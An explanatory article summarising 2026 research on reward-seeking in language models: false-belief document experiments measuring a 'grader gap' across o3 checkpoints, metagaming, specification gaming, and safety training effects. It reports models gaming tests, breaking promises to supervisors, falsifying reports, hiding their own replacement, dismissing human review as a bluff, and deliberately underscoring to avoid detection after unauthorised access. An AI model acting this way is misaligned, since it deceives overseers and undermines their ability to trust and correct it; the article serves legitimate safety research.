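What a model says it prefers may also differ from what it does. The researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little more than 60 percent of the time. That is far better than chance, given how many paintings a museum holds, but the utility function still gets many choices wrong, and the models were only saying what they would do.

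On one measure, larger models looked less like consistent maximizers. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows, and this curve fitted better in larger models. Hyperbolic discounting is a textbook source of inconsistency, though the researchers take the result as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the future.

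Suppose an agent values a payment n months away at 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, because the later payment is worth $958 to it. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth $455 and $479, so it prefers the larger one. If it keeps discounting this way, it will reverse this preference during the year, and a trader could charge it for switching in each direction. Exponential curves never produce such a reversal, but they fitted the larger models worse.

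### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

To test whether a model follows its grader, researchers need a situation where the grader rewards something people don't want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 paper by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, creates such situations by changing what the model believes.

The researchers used a language model to help write thousands of false documents about how people and graders judge Python code. Some describe a grader that gives higher scores for list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in one line. Others describe a community of users who prefer ordinary loops. Each group contains about 4,600 documents, including style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. The model being tested trains on them as it would on any other text. None of them describes an AI model obeying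 the grader, because the model might then imitate what it had read.

A second copy of the model trains on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks, which mention neither preference, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions. The grader gap is the difference between the two rates,

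$$r_1-r_2.$$

The first rate, r₁, is the share of solutions that use comprehensions when the copy writing them believes the grader wants comprehensions. The second, r₂, is the same share for the copy that believes users, the opposing party in this case, want them. The formula would give the following results for four idealized agents.

| What determines the agent's style | Comprehensions when the grader wants them | Comprehensions when users want them | Grader gap |
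|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Users' preference | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Habit | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| A distant aim that requires a good score | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The opposing party is essential because models can draw conclusions about one party from what they learn about another. In early experiments, the researchers changed beliefs about only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. Likewise, a model that cares about users could adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users share the grader's taste. It can't assume this if it has also learned that users want the opposite.

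The researchers repeated the procedure for two more style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and the other between two ways of handling errors. They also used four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which they included because it should matter little to a coding model. The four parties' sets of documents were nearly equal in total length. When the researchers repeated the training for one setting five times on different samples of the documents, the final rates differed by at most four percentage points, though the samples overlapped heavily.

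The averages over many tasks measure the gap in log-odds. A rise from 50 to 90 percent and a rise from 90 to 98.8 percent both multiply the odds by nine, so they are equal in log-odds. A model that already uses comprehensions most of the time can therefore still show a large gap.

### Does the gap find a known target?

The researchers first tried the method on models whose targets they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored its own target over every other party. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favored the grader over users by 81 points.

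The method did less well with the version meant to please users, whose gap slightly favored the grader on the three other sets of tasks. The training may be at fault, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and this version had learned its new target least thoroughly. It still leaned less toward the grader than the original did.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests, a method the false documents never mention. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader rose after this training from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking more readily than Kimi K2.5.

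The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b changed its style to suit a grader, so its training had taught it something more general than a narrow habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without ever reasoning about reward. That habit alone wouldn't lead a model to change its quotation marks to suit a grader.

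### The gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All four come from reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. For each of the three other parties, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and that party grew from the first checkpoint to the last rounds to 1.000. Gaps between those other parties changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to everyone. The grader's gap over the others clearly grew on short Python tasks, but its gap over users probably shrank on tasks that combined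 coding with an ethical dilemma.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to finish a coding task that required a certain editing tool, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and leaders who insisted on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

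| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as in the 87 percent condition. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. The checkpoints differed similarly in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report.

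When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly. While working on a task, however, later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, nearly always to consider the grader's preferences. To test whether better recall explained the growing gaps, the researchers recomputed them using only attempts in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this left at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's attempts, so better recall may explain part of the increase.

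Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain why the gap grew, since it also grew among attempts of similar length. The late checkpoint also didn't treat the documents about graders as more believable than the rest. Another possible explanation, not yet tested, is that a grader is closer to the subject of coding than a user is. The researchers suggest testing this with something even closer to coding, such as Python's official style guide.

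### Is the grader's approval an end or a means?

The grader gap can't distinguish an agent that wants a good score for its own sake from one that wants a good score so that it can pursue a distant aim. Both have the same gap in the table of idealized agents, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines reward-seeking to include both.

The experiment also doesn't show what the model takes reward to be. The documents it uses describe a grader with preferences, and a model could respond by pursuing the grader's approval, a high number in a file or the signal that updates its parameters. These goals would lead to different behavior only in situations that the documents don't describe. The results are good evidence against the view that late o3 cared only about working code or users' wishes, but they don't show whether its goal was the training reward or something close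 to it.

The increase was also measured in only one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the copies in unintended ways. An influence the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have had more effect than the grader. And because the researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, a gap near zero in a new model could simply mean that training on the documents hadn't worked.

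### Stating the preferences in the prompt

It would be much easier to tell the model in its prompt that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops. When the researchers tried this with the early and late checkpoints, both favored the grader, but the late one didn't do so consistently more. With the preferences in the user's message, the late checkpoint favored the grader over users by 69 points and the early one by 56. With the preferences in the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gap.

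The researchers think that the late checkpoint recognizes such prompts as tests, which makes its choices hard to interpret. They admit that these results are also consistent with no increase in reward-seeking, so they base their case for an increase on other evidence, mainly the experiments with false documents. The late checkpoint also scored lower on a standard test of following instructions, which would shrink its gap regardless of its goal.

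OpenAI's later model gpt-5.5 gave stranger results. When the preferences were in the user's message, it favored the grader by 40 points over users and 19 over OpenAI's leadership. The researchers then added a short label suggesting that the task contained a subtle bug, and the gaps became −5 and −9. If these gaps measured a preference between the parties, an irrelevant label reversed it, and averaging over many prompts would hide that inconsistency. Alternatively, the model may have consistently preferred to pass the test but interpreted the test differently once the label was added. In some transcripts it treated the grader's stated preference as a trap.

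### Reasoning about oversight

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of how such reasoning develops. The study defines "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as hidden tests or a monitor that might read the transcript. It covered the same stretch of o3's training. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training included no alignment tests. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test.

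In the test with the falsified report, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the rise wasn't just a result of longer reasoning. The incentives also mattered. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and it reasoned about evaluation more and more as training went on. There was no such increase when they told it that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

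Metagaming is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the grader gap, because a model can think about what its grader wants and then do something else. In one of the tests, reasoning about oversight increased, but the rate of misbehavior ended close to where it started.

The study also found that successful cheating stayed very rare in all training environments over this period. So the o3 run probably didn't teach the model to pursue reward in the way Redwood Research's training did, which was by rewarding blatant cheating, or at least that wasn't the main way. Finnveden suggests that guessing what the grader will like slightly improves the score on most tasks. That explanation fits better, though the study doesn't test it.

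### A number and a hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests whether a model asked for a single number follows the user's request or a conflicting hint about reward. For example, the user asks for an even number, but text in the prompt suggests that odd numbers earn a reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the finished o3, however the researchers worded the instructions.

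The model ignored the hint when the researchers labeled the number a "cost" or a "loss" instead of a reward, so it wasn't following every conspicuous hint. Over training, it increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade". It also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a nearly unreadable programming language. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt explained that doing so would be misaligned. A warning that a human would review its reasoning didn't stop this either, and in some attempts the reasoning included the conclusion that the warning was a bluff.

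One reader of the post argued that only a model close to wanting reward for the current task would behave like this. On this view, a schemer, or a model that wanted influence after deployment, would avoid such an obvious hack because developers could easily train the behavior away. The post's author replied that this kind of misbehavior doesn't lead companies to delay a release or retrain a model heavily, so a schemer might correctly judge that it has little to lose. A model with a distant aim could also come to rely on reward-seeking as a rule of thumb, since it rarely needs to think about the aim itself during training.

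The reply is convincing for this test, because taking the bait would be strong evidence against a long-term goal only if the model expected bad consequences from doing so. The author separately doubts that this checkpoint was pursuing a long-term plan, because it wasn't capable of long tasks.

### Do other models behave this way?

Most of the evidence so far comes from o3. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models from several companies in eight settings. Specification gaming means doing something that scores well but that developers or users didn't intend. Some of the settings can separate candidate goals that a coding agent's normal training can't:

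- In two coding settings, one of the tests expects a wrong answer. An agent that wants working code fails that test, while an agent that wants passed tests or a high score writes code to satisfy it.
- In a customer service setting, the model should send every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones.
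- In an email setting, the model decides which messages its user should read. The researchers measured how much more often it hid a recommendation to replace the email assistant, which is the model itself, than a recommendation to replace a different assistant.

Every leading model in the tests gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

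They also compared four pairs of open-weight models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model gamed more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a model that had gamed in 20 percent of attempts would game in about 26 percent after the smallest increase and 54 percent after the largest. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. All these models had trained on math and coding problems, so the tendency seems to have spread in a weaker form beyond the kinds of task that produced it.

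Part of the increase may come from greater ability. In one coding setting, the model has to complete several tasks and can game the specification by inventing an answer to one that has an empty description. Some earlier models couldn't get far enough to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't determine whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

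Giving models more room to reason increased gaming slightly overall, though the effect was mixed across settings. Telling them not to use the particular exploit reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed to begin with. This instruction almost eliminated gaming in a setting where the model could reach its sales target only by recording invalid sales, but it helped much less on coding problems with a faulty test. A model whose only goal was a high score would have no reason to obey, unless it treated the instruction as a clue to how it would be scored.

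### What safety training changed

The finished o3 went through safety training after the checkpoints in these experiments. OpenAI compared it with the late checkpoint and found very different effects from one test to another:

- In the test with the falsified report, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of attempts, and misbehavior from 95.2 to 0.7 percent.
- In an impossible coding task, where the model may falsely claim to have succeeded, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent.
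- In a test of whether the model deliberately scores badly to avoid an unwelcome consequence, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misbehavior from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

The apparent success in the first result may mean that the model learned to value honesty for its own sake, or that it stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell which happened. Training against misbehavior could also teach a reward-seeking model that graders dislike falsified reports without changing its goal of pleasing graders.

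The effects of safety training may not last if capability training follows. A comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* quotes OpenAI's observation that reasoning about the reward process increased again when models received more capability training after safety training. OpenAI hadn't studied this in depth. Visible metagaming is rare in actual use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's replies in another sample.

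### Newer models

The experiments with false documents covered o3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. The evidence on the models of 2026 concerns their awareness of graders and their cheating. Much of it comes from the companies' own reports, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* summarizes.

Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and shaped their work to fit. A monitor of the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues caution that awareness of a grader isn't a direct measure of reward-seeking.

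Claude Fable 5's internal activations differ between environments that are easy to exploit and those that are harder, and this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. So at least one recent model uses its representation of the grader to score well, although this alone doesn't show that scoring well is its goal.

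METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. With the software METR used to run it, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested.

Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." It gave up part of its score to avoid getting caught, which a model that wanted only the highest score from an automatic grader would not have done. A reward-seeker might do this if it expected a later review to affect its reward, and so might a model with aims beyond the score.
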